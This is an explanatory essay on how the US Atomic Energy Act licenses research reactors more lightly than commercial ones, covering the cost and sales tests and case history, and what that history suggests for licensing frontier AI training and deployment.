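# Research and commercial reactor licences under the US Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI licensing

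## How US law licenses research reactors and commercial reactors

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allows companies and universities in the United States to own and run nuclear reactors under two main kinds of licence. A reactor for industrial or commercial purposes, usually a power plant, needs a licence under Section 103. A reactor for research needs one under Section 104, where Congress ordered the regulator to keep its rules to a minimum. Anyone who drafts a licensing scheme for advanced AI faces a comparable choice, because a developer can train and study a model without selling it, and a legislature could regulate that work more lightly than a commercial launch. Congress chose lighter regulation for research reactors seventy years ago, so there is a long record to study.

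### Why every reactor needs a licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy close to a government monopoly. By 1954 Congress also wanted private money and private engineers in the field. The opening sections of the 1954 Act give its aims as to "strengthen free competition in private enterprise" and to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses, as far as security and public health allowed. Until Congress changed the rule in 1964, however, the government still owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, so a utility could own a reactor but not its fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member commission that also promoted the technology, oversaw the new private owners. In 1975 its regulatory work passed to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed civilian reactors ever since.

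Section 101 of the Act makes it unlawful to build, own, use, import or export a reactor without a licence under Section 103 or Section 104. It does not exempt small reactors, teaching reactors or non-profit owners. The University of New Mexico, Idaho State University and Texas A&M University each have a reactor rated at only 5 watts. *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's most recent large revision of its research reactor rules, lists all three universities as licensees.

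Congress exempted from licensing military reactors and those that contractors run for the government's own nuclear programme, which today are mainly the Department of Energy's. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with test data from Department of Energy or Department of War demonstration reactors. The applicant must still meet the NRC's requirements and point out any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

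### The text of Sections 103 and 104

Section 103 covers reactors "for industrial or commercial purposes". The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) sets three conditions for applicants. The proposed activity must serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it will use. The applicant must be equipped to follow the Commission's safety standards and agree to do so, and must also agree to provide technical information that the Commission needs for security or safety. A licence lasts at most forty years from the start of operation and is renewable. Section 103 contains no instruction to regulate lightly, and the Commission may attach any conditions it sets by rule to carry out the purposes of the Act.

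Section 104 is different. It has three licensing subsections, and Congress put a minimum-regulation order in each.

Section 104(a) covers reactors used in medical therapy. The Commission must allow as much effective therapy as the supply of nuclear material permits, with the least regulation consistent with security and public health. Hardly anyone needs this licence now. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (White and Lutz, 2024), a guide from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, reports that no operating US reactor was used for radiotherapy in 2024.

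Section 104(b) originally covered reactors meant to demonstrate commercial value. The 1954 wording required the AEC to regulate these reactors lightly, but on terms compatible with the commercial licence that might come later. Congress closed the section to almost all new plants in 1970.

Section 104(c) provides the research licence itself, which covers reactors "useful in the conduct of research and development activities". Since 2019, their owners have also been allowed to sell energy and services within limits. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* contains the current text. The Commission must impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that lets it meet its duty to protect security, health and safety and "will permit the conduct of widespread and diverse research and development". The NRC's broad definition of research and development, in eCFR's *Definitions*, extends from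 theoretical analysis to practical application "for experimental and demonstration purposes", including the experimental production and testing of equipment.

Research reactors are still substantially regulated under Section 104(c). The minimum regulation it calls for must be enough to protect security and the public, and the Commission decides how much is enough. White and Lutz describe both classes of reactor as meeting the same standards for public health and safety, through different requirements and guidance. A university with a Section 104(c) licence still needs emergency and security plans, and its operators must pass NRC examinations. Inspectors come every year if the reactor's thermal power (heat output) is 2 megawatts or more, and about every two years if it is less. The Commission must also refuse a licence that it thinks would endanger national security or public health, as it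 must under Section 103.

### Three reactors and their duties

Three reactors serve as examples. The first is a 6-megawatt research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge. The second is a 20-megawatt reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory in Maryland. The NRC classes it as a testing facility, its term for a larger or riskier kind of research-licensed reactor. The third is a new power plant of the usual large size, with a thermal output in the thousands of megawatts.

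The owners of all three reactors must write a safety analysis report that describes the design and site and analyses the accidents that could happen there. NRC staff check the power plant's report against a review manual called NUREG-0800, and the other two against NUREG-1537, a manual for non-power reactors. An ordinary research reactor such as MIT's then faces fewer requirements. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, reviews power plants and testing facilities, but the law does not require it to review research reactors. Since 1957 Congress has also required a public hearing before the regulator permits construction of a power plant or testing facility, even if nobody objects. For a research reactor, someone with a stake has to request a hearing.

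| | MIT research reactor | NIST testing facility | Large power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Section 104(c) | Section 104(c) | Section 103 |
| Review manual | NUREG-1537 | NUREG-1537 | NUREG-0800 |
| Advisory committee review | Not required | Required | Required |
| Hearing before construction | On request | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Accident dose criterion | 1 rem | 25 rem | 25 rem |
| Emergency planning zone | A few hundred metres at most | A few hundred metres | About 10 miles |
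| Licence term | No fixed end | Up to 40 years, renewable | Up to 40 years, renewable |
| Annual NRC fee | Exempt | Payable | Payable (millions of dollars) |
| Liability insurance | None required | None required | $500 million, plus a share in an industry pool |

The rem is a unit of radiation dose. The NRC limits the dose a member of the public may receive from a facility's normal operation to 0.1 rem a year. The accident criterion instead limits the dose that an applicant calculates someone off the site would receive in a postulated accident.

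The last two rows depend more on who owns the reactor than on what it is for. The NRC's annual fee rules apply to research reactors, testing facilities and power plants (Syfert, *10 C.F.R. § 171.3*). MIT is exempt as a non-profit educational institution. Congress also exempted some federally owned research reactors, but only up to 10 megawatts, and NIST's reactor exceeds that limit. The insurance regulations (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014) set the amounts of cover in one subpart and deal with federal agencies and non-profit universities in others, because the government indemnifies these owners instead. A private company with a research reactor pays the fee and buys the insurance.

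The missing end date on MIT's licence is new, and its history shows that statutory wording has little effect by itself. From 1976, the NRC gave research reactors seeking renewal a technical review as full as their first. Power plants, though more hazardous, later got a narrower renewal review, mostly of ageing equipment. Research reactors struggled with the full review because they have few staff. Some have a single part-time employee, and even the higher-powered ones have only four or five full-time staff. The NRC also put their renewals on hold twice, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and after the attacks of September 2001. Several reactors ran for many years past the end of their licences, which the rules allow while an application is pending.

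The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to streamline licence renewal in 2008. It issued the final rule in December 2024, seventy years after Congress had asked for minimum regulation. The rule removes the end date from licences for research reactors other than testing facilities, and instead requires an updated safety report at least every five years. The Commission reasoned that the radiological risk is low, that decades of operation had revealed few problems with ageing, and that the designs barely change. All the licensees together request about five licence amendments a year. The Commission expected the rule to save it $12 million over twenty years and to save licensees $5.5 million. An order of February 2025, listed in Justia's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission February 12, 2025* (2025), began to apply the rule to existing licences.

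Other rules in the table may also change. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to license reactors faster. The agency has since proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations, as Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports. In November 2026 it announced a rule to focus the advisory committee's reviews on novel designs and safety-significant issues. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

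### Hazard as well as purpose

MIT and NIST have the same kind of licence, and both run their reactors for research. But NIST's column in the table is much more like the power plant's than MIT's is, because NIST's reactor poses a greater hazard.

For decades the NRC measured hazard by thermal power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission classed a research-licensed reactor as a testing facility if its power was above 10 megawatts. The threshold fell to 1 megawatt if the reactor had any of these features:

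- a loop circulating through the core for experiments on fuel
- liquid fuel
- an experimental space in the core of more than 16 square inches in cross-section

NIST objected to the 10-megawatt line, which it called arbitrary, and asked for a test based on risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission largely agreed. It admitted that nobody had explicitly documented the technical basis for either threshold, and that power alone is a poor guide because it leaves out the safety features and barriers that stand between the fuel and the public. Since 29 January 2025 the test has been the accident dose. A research-licensed reactor is a testing facility if its analysed accidents could give someone off the site more than 1 rem. The Commission may also put a reactor in the class if it decides that the design, operation or use, and the associated risk, warrant it. (The old power thresholds survive in the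 fee exemption, because Congress wrote them into statute.)

The Environmental Protection Agency recommends that people shelter or evacuate when they would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem in the early phase of a radiological incident, and recommends no protective action below 1 rem. So an ordinary research reactor is now, roughly, one whose neighbours would not need to shelter or evacuate during the worst accident its owner has to analyse.

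This also explains why the table seems to hold the more dangerous reactors to a looser standard. An owner who cannot show a dose below 1 rem may still get a licence, with a criterion of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, but must go through a stricter process that includes siting rules, review by the advisory committee, an environmental impact statement and a licence that expires. The gap was wider before the new rule, because the NRC judged accidents at research reactors against the 0.1 rem limit for normal operation. In a 1972 case about Columbia University's reactor, an appeal board had already found the public dose limit too strict for judging accidents, even though the limit was then five times higher.

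Most research reactors pass the new test comfortably. Of the 26 that sit in pools or tanks of water, 24 need no emergency cooling system, because they cannot produce enough heat after shutdown to damage their fuel. MIT's is one of the two exceptions, and it needs the system only for a limited time after shutdown. Congress wanted research regulated lightly, but most research reactors are small enough that they would probably have got mild rules on grounds of hazard alone. This makes it hard to tell from their general record whether the rules are mild because of the reactors' purpose or their low hazard. The testing facility separates the two explanations, because its purpose is still research but its hazard is higher, and it loses most of the leniency.

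NIST's reactor is the only licensed member of the class at present, but Kairos Power's Hermes test reactor in Tennessee will join it, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC amends non-power reactor licensing regulations*.

Two reactors with the same calculated accident dose can still have different licence terms because their owners use them for different purposes. The NRC recognises commercial non-power reactors that pass the same 1 rem test as university reactors, but Section 103 limits their licences to forty years, as it does for all commercial facilities, however safe.

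### Construction permits and operating licences

Reactor law also divides licensing by stage, a division that is easy to confuse with the one between research and commercial reactors. Under the NRC's traditional procedure, in Part 50 of its regulations, an owner needs a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before running it. The applicant submits a preliminary safety analysis of the design and site for the construction permit, then a final analysis for the operating licence, including a final evaluation of the accident dose.

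Writers on AI licensing who cite the NRC often have these two stages in mind, as a pattern for requiring one permission before a developer trains a model and another before its release. The stages apply whatever a reactor's purpose, so research reactors go through them too. Kairos Power, for example, has a construction permit for Hermes and must get an operating licence before it can start the reactor. An AI law could therefore copy the two stages without any relief for research, or require a single approval and still regulate research more lightly.

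The division into stages is also more flexible than the division by purpose. Under Part 52 of the regulations, a power company can apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation in one step. Applicants for a combined licence must still state what the reactor is for.

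## Deciding when a reactor stops being research

A reactor can serve both research and commercial purposes, so its owner's stated purpose does not always settle which licence it needs. An experimental plant may sell its electricity, and a power company may build a plant partly to learn whether the design is profitable. US law has used three tests to decide when such a reactor counts as commercial. Until 1970, a reactor counted as commercial only if the Atomic Energy Commission had found that its type had practical value. The regulator later looked at how much of a reactor's annual cost went on commercial work. Since 2019, Congress has capped the share of costs that a research reactor's owner may recover from sales.

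### The finding of practical value

Under the 1954 Act the AEC could issue commercial licences under Section 103 only after it found in writing that a type of reactor was developed enough to be "of practical value for industrial or commercial purposes". Until then a power company could get a Section 104(b) licence, on the theory that its plant would help demonstrate that value. The finding covered a whole type of reactor, so a single decision would move all later plants of that type to Section 103.

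The phrase came from the 1946 Act. Bechhoefer (1970), in *Antitrust Powers of the AEC*, traces it to a fear that somebody would invent a pill that could heat a whole town from a pail of water. The drafters wanted Congress to have time to legislate before anyone got a licence for such an invention. In 1954 the finding took on more practical uses. It marked the point at which government aid should stop and companies would have to compete for scarce uranium.

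Sterling Cole, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told the House in 1954 that the AEC would make the finding once a type of reactor could compete economically. By the end of 1963 that point seemed close. Jersey Central Power & Light announced that it would build a 515-megawatt (electric) plant without government help. The same month, the president of the National Coal Association wrote to the AEC demanding a formal decision.

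In January 1966 the AEC declined to make the finding. The D.C. Circuit's *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the main court case on the test, records the AEC's reasons. The plants then running produced up to about 200 megawatts and could not compete with coal. Plants of 400 to 500 megawatts were still under construction. Utilities were already ordering plants of more than 600 megawatts, but the AEC wanted operating data. Its staff thought the utilities' willingness to take the risk was impressive but not sufficient proof.

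Each step of this argument is reasonable, but the AEC could have repeated it for as long as reactors kept getting bigger, because the newest plants would always be larger than the ones with a track record. In January 1968, when two of the intermediate plants had been licensed to operate, the AEC said the situation was essentially the same. A month later its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told a safety conference that more than half of the new steam generating capacity announced in 1966 and 1967 was nuclear.

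The AEC never made the finding for power reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (1971) reported in its review of 1970 that it had issued every power reactor licence up to that December under Section 104(b), which meant they were all legally classed as research and development. At the end of the year, 18 licensed plants were authorised to operate and 53 more were under construction, the largest of them rated at 1,140 megawatts.

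### Who gained and who objected

For a Section 103 application, the Attorney General had up to 90 days to advise whether the licence would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws. Section 104(b) had no such step, and the AEC held that it had no power to consider antitrust questions under that section. Atomic Insights' *Licensing demonstration reactors in the United States* (2015), a blog post by a former employee of a reactor developer, lists other benefits of Section 104(b). Licensees could lease fuel from the AEC on favourable terms, sometimes for nothing, and could get a guaranteed price for the plutonium their reactors made and useful arrangements with AEC laboratories.

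By the late 1960s uranium was plentiful and the government had stopped assisting the standard water-cooled designs. Bechhoefer concluded that the only real difference left between the two licences was how they dealt with monopoly.

Plants with 104(b) licences still went through the AEC's safety reviews and public hearings, so the research label mainly deprived the public of antitrust review. A research label could do the public much more harm under an AI law that reserved its main safety duties for commercial systems and let an agency put off deciding which systems were commercial.

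Coal companies objected because they were paying taxes to subsidise a competitor. Joseph Moody, president of the National Coal Policy Conference, based his case on the AEC's own statements about how competitive nuclear power had become. The coal lobby argued that reactors must have practical value if utilities were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

Small, publicly owned municipal utilities had a different complaint. They feared that private utilities would control the cheap power from very large plants, and some wanted to buy a share. Bechhoefer points out that the size of the plants caused this problem, whatever their fuel. But the towns found it much simpler to intervene in an AEC licensing case than to bring an antitrust suit.

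### *Cities of Statesville* and Fermi 1

Eleven North Carolina municipalities and a company formed to represent them challenged permits for three reactors that Duke Power was building in Oconee County, South Carolina. Duke expected to invest about $341 million and increase its generating capacity by 40 percent. Municipal utilities in Massachusetts brought a parallel case over the Vermont Yankee plant, which belonged to a company set up by ten New England utilities. Both groups argued that the plants were commercial, and that the AEC should have used Section 103 and considered the antitrust laws.

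The full D.C. Circuit ruled for the AEC in December 1969. It asked only whether the agency had acted reasonably, and found that the AEC's demand for cost data matched what Cole had told the House. The majority also thought the market for nuclear power was still uncertain, citing three New York utilities that were putting $170 million into an oil-fired plant and a *Wall Street Journal* report that others were returning to coal, oil and gas. On antitrust, the majority noted that Congress had attached the Attorney General's review to Section 103 alone. In 1954 Congress had also dropped an older instruction to refuse licences that might foster monopoly.

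The municipalities did gain something from the decision, because all the judges agreed that a construction permit under Section 104(b) did not guarantee an operating licence under the same section. If the AEC found practical value before the plants were ready to run, it would have to license them under Section 103, with antitrust review. The AEC's lawyer told the court that the agency could decide the question of practical value during 1970, using data from the intermediate plants.

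Judge Leventhal, joined by two colleagues, accepted the result but thought the majority too deferential. He argued that fuel prices, interest rates and pollution policy change too quickly for anyone to calculate exactly when a reactor becomes competitive. He thought it was enough that a type of plant had a commercially significant role somewhere in the country. He also wanted judges to separate the technical questions from the legal question of how much proof Congress meant the AEC to demand. That seems right, because knowing how to estimate a plant's running costs doesn't tell a nuclear engineer how long an agency may wait before applying a statute.

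The court took its step-by-step view of licensing from a 1961 Supreme Court case about a very different reactor, Fermi 1, which the Power Reactor Development Company was building in Michigan. Labour unions had challenged the reactor's construction permit. Fermi 1 was a sodium-cooled fast breeder, designed to make more fuel than it used. Its authorised thermal power of 200 megawatts was small for a power station but ten times that of NIST's research reactor today.

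In October 1966 a malfunction melted some of Fermi 1's fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission described the melting as localised. The reactor stayed shut for nearly four years while the company modified it. The Commission's examiners then retested the operators on revised procedures. The plant restarted in July 1970 and reached full authorised power that October.

Duke's reactors were research reactors in little more than name, but Fermi 1 was a real demonstration of an unfamiliar technology. The practical value test therefore put it in the right category, and it still had a serious accident. The accident points to a deeper problem with the test than the AEC's delay. Nobody has much experience of running a new design, so it lacks a commercial record and is hard to make safe. A law that regulates a technology lightly until it has proved its commercial worth will therefore regulate it most lightly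 when people understand it least.

### Congress changes the question in 1970

The AEC had told Congress that the line between developmental and commercial plants was somewhat arbitrary and that the original reasons for it had faded. It opened another proceeding on practical value in June 1970, but Congress acted first. *Public Law 91-560* (1970), approved on 19 December, abolished the finding of practical value. From then on, a new reactor for industrial or commercial purposes needed a Section 103 licence, however immature its design.

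The exceptions, which stayed under section 104(b), were plants that already had a permit or licence under it, plants from the AEC's own power demonstration programme, and plants that Congress specifically authorised. Duke's three reactors therefore kept their research label. But Congress gave a right to antitrust review to anyone who had tried to raise the issue when the AEC was considering a 104(b) construction permit. The review would take place before the operating licence was issued. The North Carolina towns, which had lost in court a year earlier, were now entitled to the review they had asked for.

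Congress strengthened the review for new plants. It gave the Attorney General up to 180 days and required the AEC to make its own finding on competition. After weighing other matters, such as the area's need for power, the AEC could refuse the licence or attach conditions.

The same law widened the official list of research activities to include demonstrations of commercial and industrial advances. A company could therefore still apply for a research licence under Section 104(c) for a reactor built to show that a product worked. The regulator needed a way to tell such a reactor from one run as an ordinary business.

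### The 50 percent cost test

The AEC's successor used a numerical rule in section 50.22 of its regulations. As Atomic Insights quoted it in 2015, a reactor useful for research counted as commercial if more than 50 percent of the annual cost of owning and operating it was "devoted to" making products or energy for sale, or to selling services. Research, education and training did not count towards the 50 percent, even when customers paid for them.

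This test has clear advantages over the old one. It applies to one reactor rather than a whole type, it doesn't require a forecast of coal prices, and an owner can estimate the result before building anything.

The rule is less precise than it looks, however. Atomic Insights treats it as a limit on revenue, so that sales may not exceed half of the reactor's costs, but the wording concerns how the owner spends money. Suppose a reactor costs $20 million a year, and its owner spends $9 million of this on making medical isotopes, which sell for $25 million. Only 45 percent of the cost goes on commercial production, so the reactor passes the test as written, but it would fail a revenue test because its sales exceed its entire budget.

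Someone also has to divide the shared costs between research and commercial work. A reactor can irradiate a researcher's sample and a customer's isotopes at the same time, using the same fuel and operators. If the owner assigns most of the fuel and staff to research, the commercial share falls, even though nothing about the reactor has changed. One reader of the post suggested that creative accounting could be very useful here.

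Few people seem to have considered using the rule to license power reactors. At a government workshop in September 2015, an NRC official said that demonstration reactors could not generate electricity. The blog's author objected from the audience and cited the regulation. After checking with the agency's lawyers, the official agreed that the provision existed and might be usable, but said it needed more research.

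### The sales limits of 2019

Congress put a new test into Section 104(c) itself in January 2019, with the stated purpose of encouraging private investment in research and test reactors. Under the U.S. Code, the owner of a research reactor can now recover up to 75 percent of its annual costs by selling energy and other services, "of which not more than 50 percent may be through sales of energy". Income from research, education and training is again exempt.

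This test is based on revenue, so nobody has to divide up shared costs. But the 50 percent could be a share of the reactor's total annual costs or of the money the owner recovers through sales. The table applies both readings to a reactor that costs $20 million a year, which makes the overall limit on sales $15 million.

| Energy sales | Service sales | Sales as share of costs | Energy as share of costs | Energy as share of sales | Within the limits? |
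|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | $8m | 70% | 30% | 43% | Yes |
| $9m | $5m | 70% | 45% | 64% | Depends on the reading |
| $8m | $8m | 80% | 40% | 50% | No, total too high |
| $11m | $0 | 55% | 55% | 100% | No, too much energy |

The reactor with $9 million of energy sales is within the limits if the 50 percent refers to total costs, which would allow up to $10 million. It exceeds them if the 50 percent refers to the amount recovered, which would allow only $7 million.

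The words "of which" fit either reading, but setting the limit at half of total costs makes better sense of the provision as a whole. If the limit were half of the amount recovered, an owner who sold only energy would exceed it with the first dollar of sales, because energy would make up 100 percent of the sales. That would be a strange result in a law that allows sales of services, "energy, or both". Still, a company deciding whether to finance the $9 million reactor would want the NRC's answer in writing first.

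The new limits are looser than the old rule. A reactor that recovers 70 percent of its costs from sales would have been commercial under Atomic Insights' reading of the 50 percent test, but can now be a research reactor. It can also make a profit, because income from research contracts does not count towards either limit. If the owner in the table's top row also earned $10 million from research contracts, its income would be $24 million against costs of $20 million.

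Because the limits are percentages of cost, the operator of a more expensive reactor is allowed to sell more. The limits apply only to sales, so a manufacturer that used all of a reactor's power in its own factory would stay within them, although the NRC could still decide that the reactor served an industrial purpose and needed a Section 103 licence. An AI developer that kept a powerful model for its own use would likewise stay within a limit based on sales.

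None of these percentages measures danger. The NRC assesses danger separately, using the accident dose test for testing facilities, so it can be wrong about whether a reactor is commercial without misjudging its safety.

### Using demonstration results in a commercial application

A company can also test a reactor without an NRC licence if the Energy or Defense Department authorises it as a government project (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). Some companies in the Department of Energy's Reactor Pilot Program now want to turn their demonstration reactors into commercial products, which requires an NRC licence.

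In Executive Order 14300 the President told the NRC to create a faster way to approve reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested and that had functioned safely. The order limits the NRC's review to risks from new uses, leaving out those the department had already addressed. On 2 April 2026 the NRC proposed a rule for licensing such reactors. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that developers should not have to start over when another agency had already done the hard work, as Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) reported. Twelve NRC staff were already working inside the Energy Department's pilot projects.

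The NRC already required applicants with novel designs to show that their safety features work. Under the new rule, they may cite an earlier authorisation to help show this, if they identify how it satisfies the NRC's regulations.

The NRC could simply defer to the other department, and Nuclear News noted that people had questioned the agency's independence over this and related work. Nieh replied that the NRC would not rubber-stamp anything and that no other agency would tell it what to decide. Beyond Nuclear (2026) and twelve other groups filed joint comments in May, among 136 submissions. In response, according to Newsroom America, the NRC restated applicants' legal duties in the final rule and added examples of the information they may use.

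The rule is a narrower change than the executive order suggests. Cole had told Congress in 1954 that a research licence should never become a commercial one, and that the owner would have to apply for a commercial licence like anybody else. Companies still have to apply, but they can now submit another department's safety work with the application. How well the rule works will depend on how willing the NRC is to reject that work when it does not fit the new plant.

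According to Gayed's *The NRC Will Stop Re-Testing Reactors the Government Already Ran* (2026), the final rule of 22 October 2026 was due to take effect on 25 November. On 23 November the NRC issued staff guidance, which Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes as voluntary and limited to selected areas of the requirements. How much time an applicant saves will depend on what the demonstration covered. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, has said that the scope of the pilot project and the changes made in the commercial version matter most. For example, a reactor that ran on a remote federal site may have produced good evidence about its cooling system but none about how to evacuate a town.

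## Choosing which AI activities need a licence

Most writers who apply nuclear history to AI focus on weapons and diplomacy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four groups. Three cover the early atomic age, rivalry between states, and international institutions and agreements. The fourth, which is relatively new, covers domestic safety regulation, and Hatz discusses only seven works in it.

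Some of these works treat the NRC as a possible model for an AI regulator. Several propose a single outside body with a clear mandate, and some would have it monitor AI systems during development and testing as well as after release. One would require developers to show that certain risks fall below preset limits. Others draw on the nuclear industry's liability rules and incident reporting. Hatz mentions neither research reactors nor Section 104. The works she describes tend to conclude from the regulation of nuclear power that a regulator should supervise development closely, but Congress told the NRC to do nearly the opposite with research.

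### Training, release and computing power

The simplest AI licence would be a deployment licence, meaning government permission to release a frontier model to outside users. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers could still train and study models without a licence. This would favour research more than US reactor law does, since even a 5-watt teaching reactor needs a licence. A stricter law would also require a development licence before a company trained a frontier model.

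The case for a development licence is that a model can do harm before its release. Somebody may steal it, or its developer may use it inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. Such a developer might never apply for a deployment licence, because it would not be releasing anything.

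Like nuclear law, US aviation and biosecurity rules are precedents for regulating research before anyone sells a product. Anyone who tests an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate. Most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) suggests that the government could issue separate licences for a data centre, for training a model there, and for offering the model to customers. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's hardware at the time, so Microsoft would have needed the first licence and OpenAI the other two. The licences would require secure facilities and regular tests for dangerous capabilities during training. Smith makes no exception for research, so an experimental model would face the same tests as a commercial one.

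Smith also describes a lighter arrangement, in which a developer needs a licence only to deploy a model but must then show that it trained the model safely. Developers would file one fewer application, but the regulator would have no control over a model that nobody plans to release. If the training site was insecure, a thief could also have taken the model months before the regulator asked about it.

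*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes the most detailed set of thresholds. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and would have to submit plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and would have to keep track of their hardware and check who their customers were. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic for applications much like existing ones.

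A data centre running exactly at the second numerical threshold would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the first. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not, in a practical time, train a model that needs a licence on their own. This may be sensible, because a developer could otherwise split a large training run between several small sites, but it would also cover computing centres whose operators have no interest in frontier models.

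Under ControlAI's proposal, a university could train a model below 10^25 FLOP without a training licence, and so could a company with a product to sell, because the exemption depends on training compute. The proposal would also ban some activities at any scale, including the use of AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, that ban would stop a researcher from using a coding model to help build a small experimental model. Section 104(c) protects research in general, whereas ControlAI's proposal treats one kind of research as too dangerous to license.

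### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Yet o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in a California bill that year.

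Training compute is also hard to count. Developers often restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the total should include the wasted work or the computing used to generate artificial training data. A law could avoid these questions by covering any model with dangerous capabilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what the law should require of these companies. The options they mention range from disclosing their riskiest activities to oversight like that of a nuclear power plant, with constant inspections and security clearances for staff.

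A spending threshold has practical advantages over the tests that reactor law has used. The threshold is a number in the statute, so an agency could not put off applying it as the AEC did under Section 104(b). A company's accountants would have to separate AI research from other spending, but they would not have to divide a shared budget between research and commercial work, which the NRC's 50 percent cost test required. A company might try to spread its spending across subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such attempts would be obvious.

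Oddly, however, this proposal would bring a company under the law because it does so much research, whereas Section 104(c) gives a reactor's owner lighter rules for doing research. A university would almost always stay below the $1 billion threshold and escape the law, but so would a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

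### Licensing models and classifying research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how American courts would treat government approval requirements for training and releasing models, and the classification of AI research as secret.

They model the approval system partly on the NRC's construction permit and operating licence. They are most interested in the requirement that a reactor have features to prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest isolating a model from outside networks and stopping anyone from moving its weights, the numbers that training produces, out of the developer's control. They want developers to make a case for safety before training begins. They also argue that the system must cover universities as well as companies to screen every powerful model, so academic research would get no relief.

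Mark and Scher think no US agency could set up an AI licensing system on its own authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance, and AI licensing would surely be one. NIST can write AI standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, relied partly on the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, so Mark and Scher think it would be a risky basis for restricting the release of models.

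Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of its own powers. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Judge Leventhal took a similar position in *Cities of Statesville*, while the majority asked only whether the AEC's reading was reasonable. If Congress wants lighter rules for AI research, it would therefore be wise to define research in the statute, because it can no longer count on courts to accept the agency's definition.

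The slow pace of rulemaking is another problem. A major new rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a second review. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time it takes to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process. But an exempt agency would hear fewer complaints like NIST's about the 10-megawatt threshold, which helped persuade the NRC to adopt a better test for research reactors.

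Secrecy is harder to defend in court than licensing. Under the First Amendment, a rule that requires permission before someone speaks is called a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss with each other, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions for a machine. Even if a court treated a model as speech, they think it could still uphold a licensing requirement. The law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

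A judge might also decide that the safety tests target particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban support for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

An order not to publish research must meet a much stricter test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the test was whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher doubt that predictions about future AI systems would meet that test without hard evidence.

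The closest precedent again comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which regulates some kinds of research strictly. It restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The restriction covers private and academic work and applies from the moment the information exists, so lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist at a university with a lightly regulated reactor could still break the law by sharing an idea for a bomb.

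The courts have barely tested this rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

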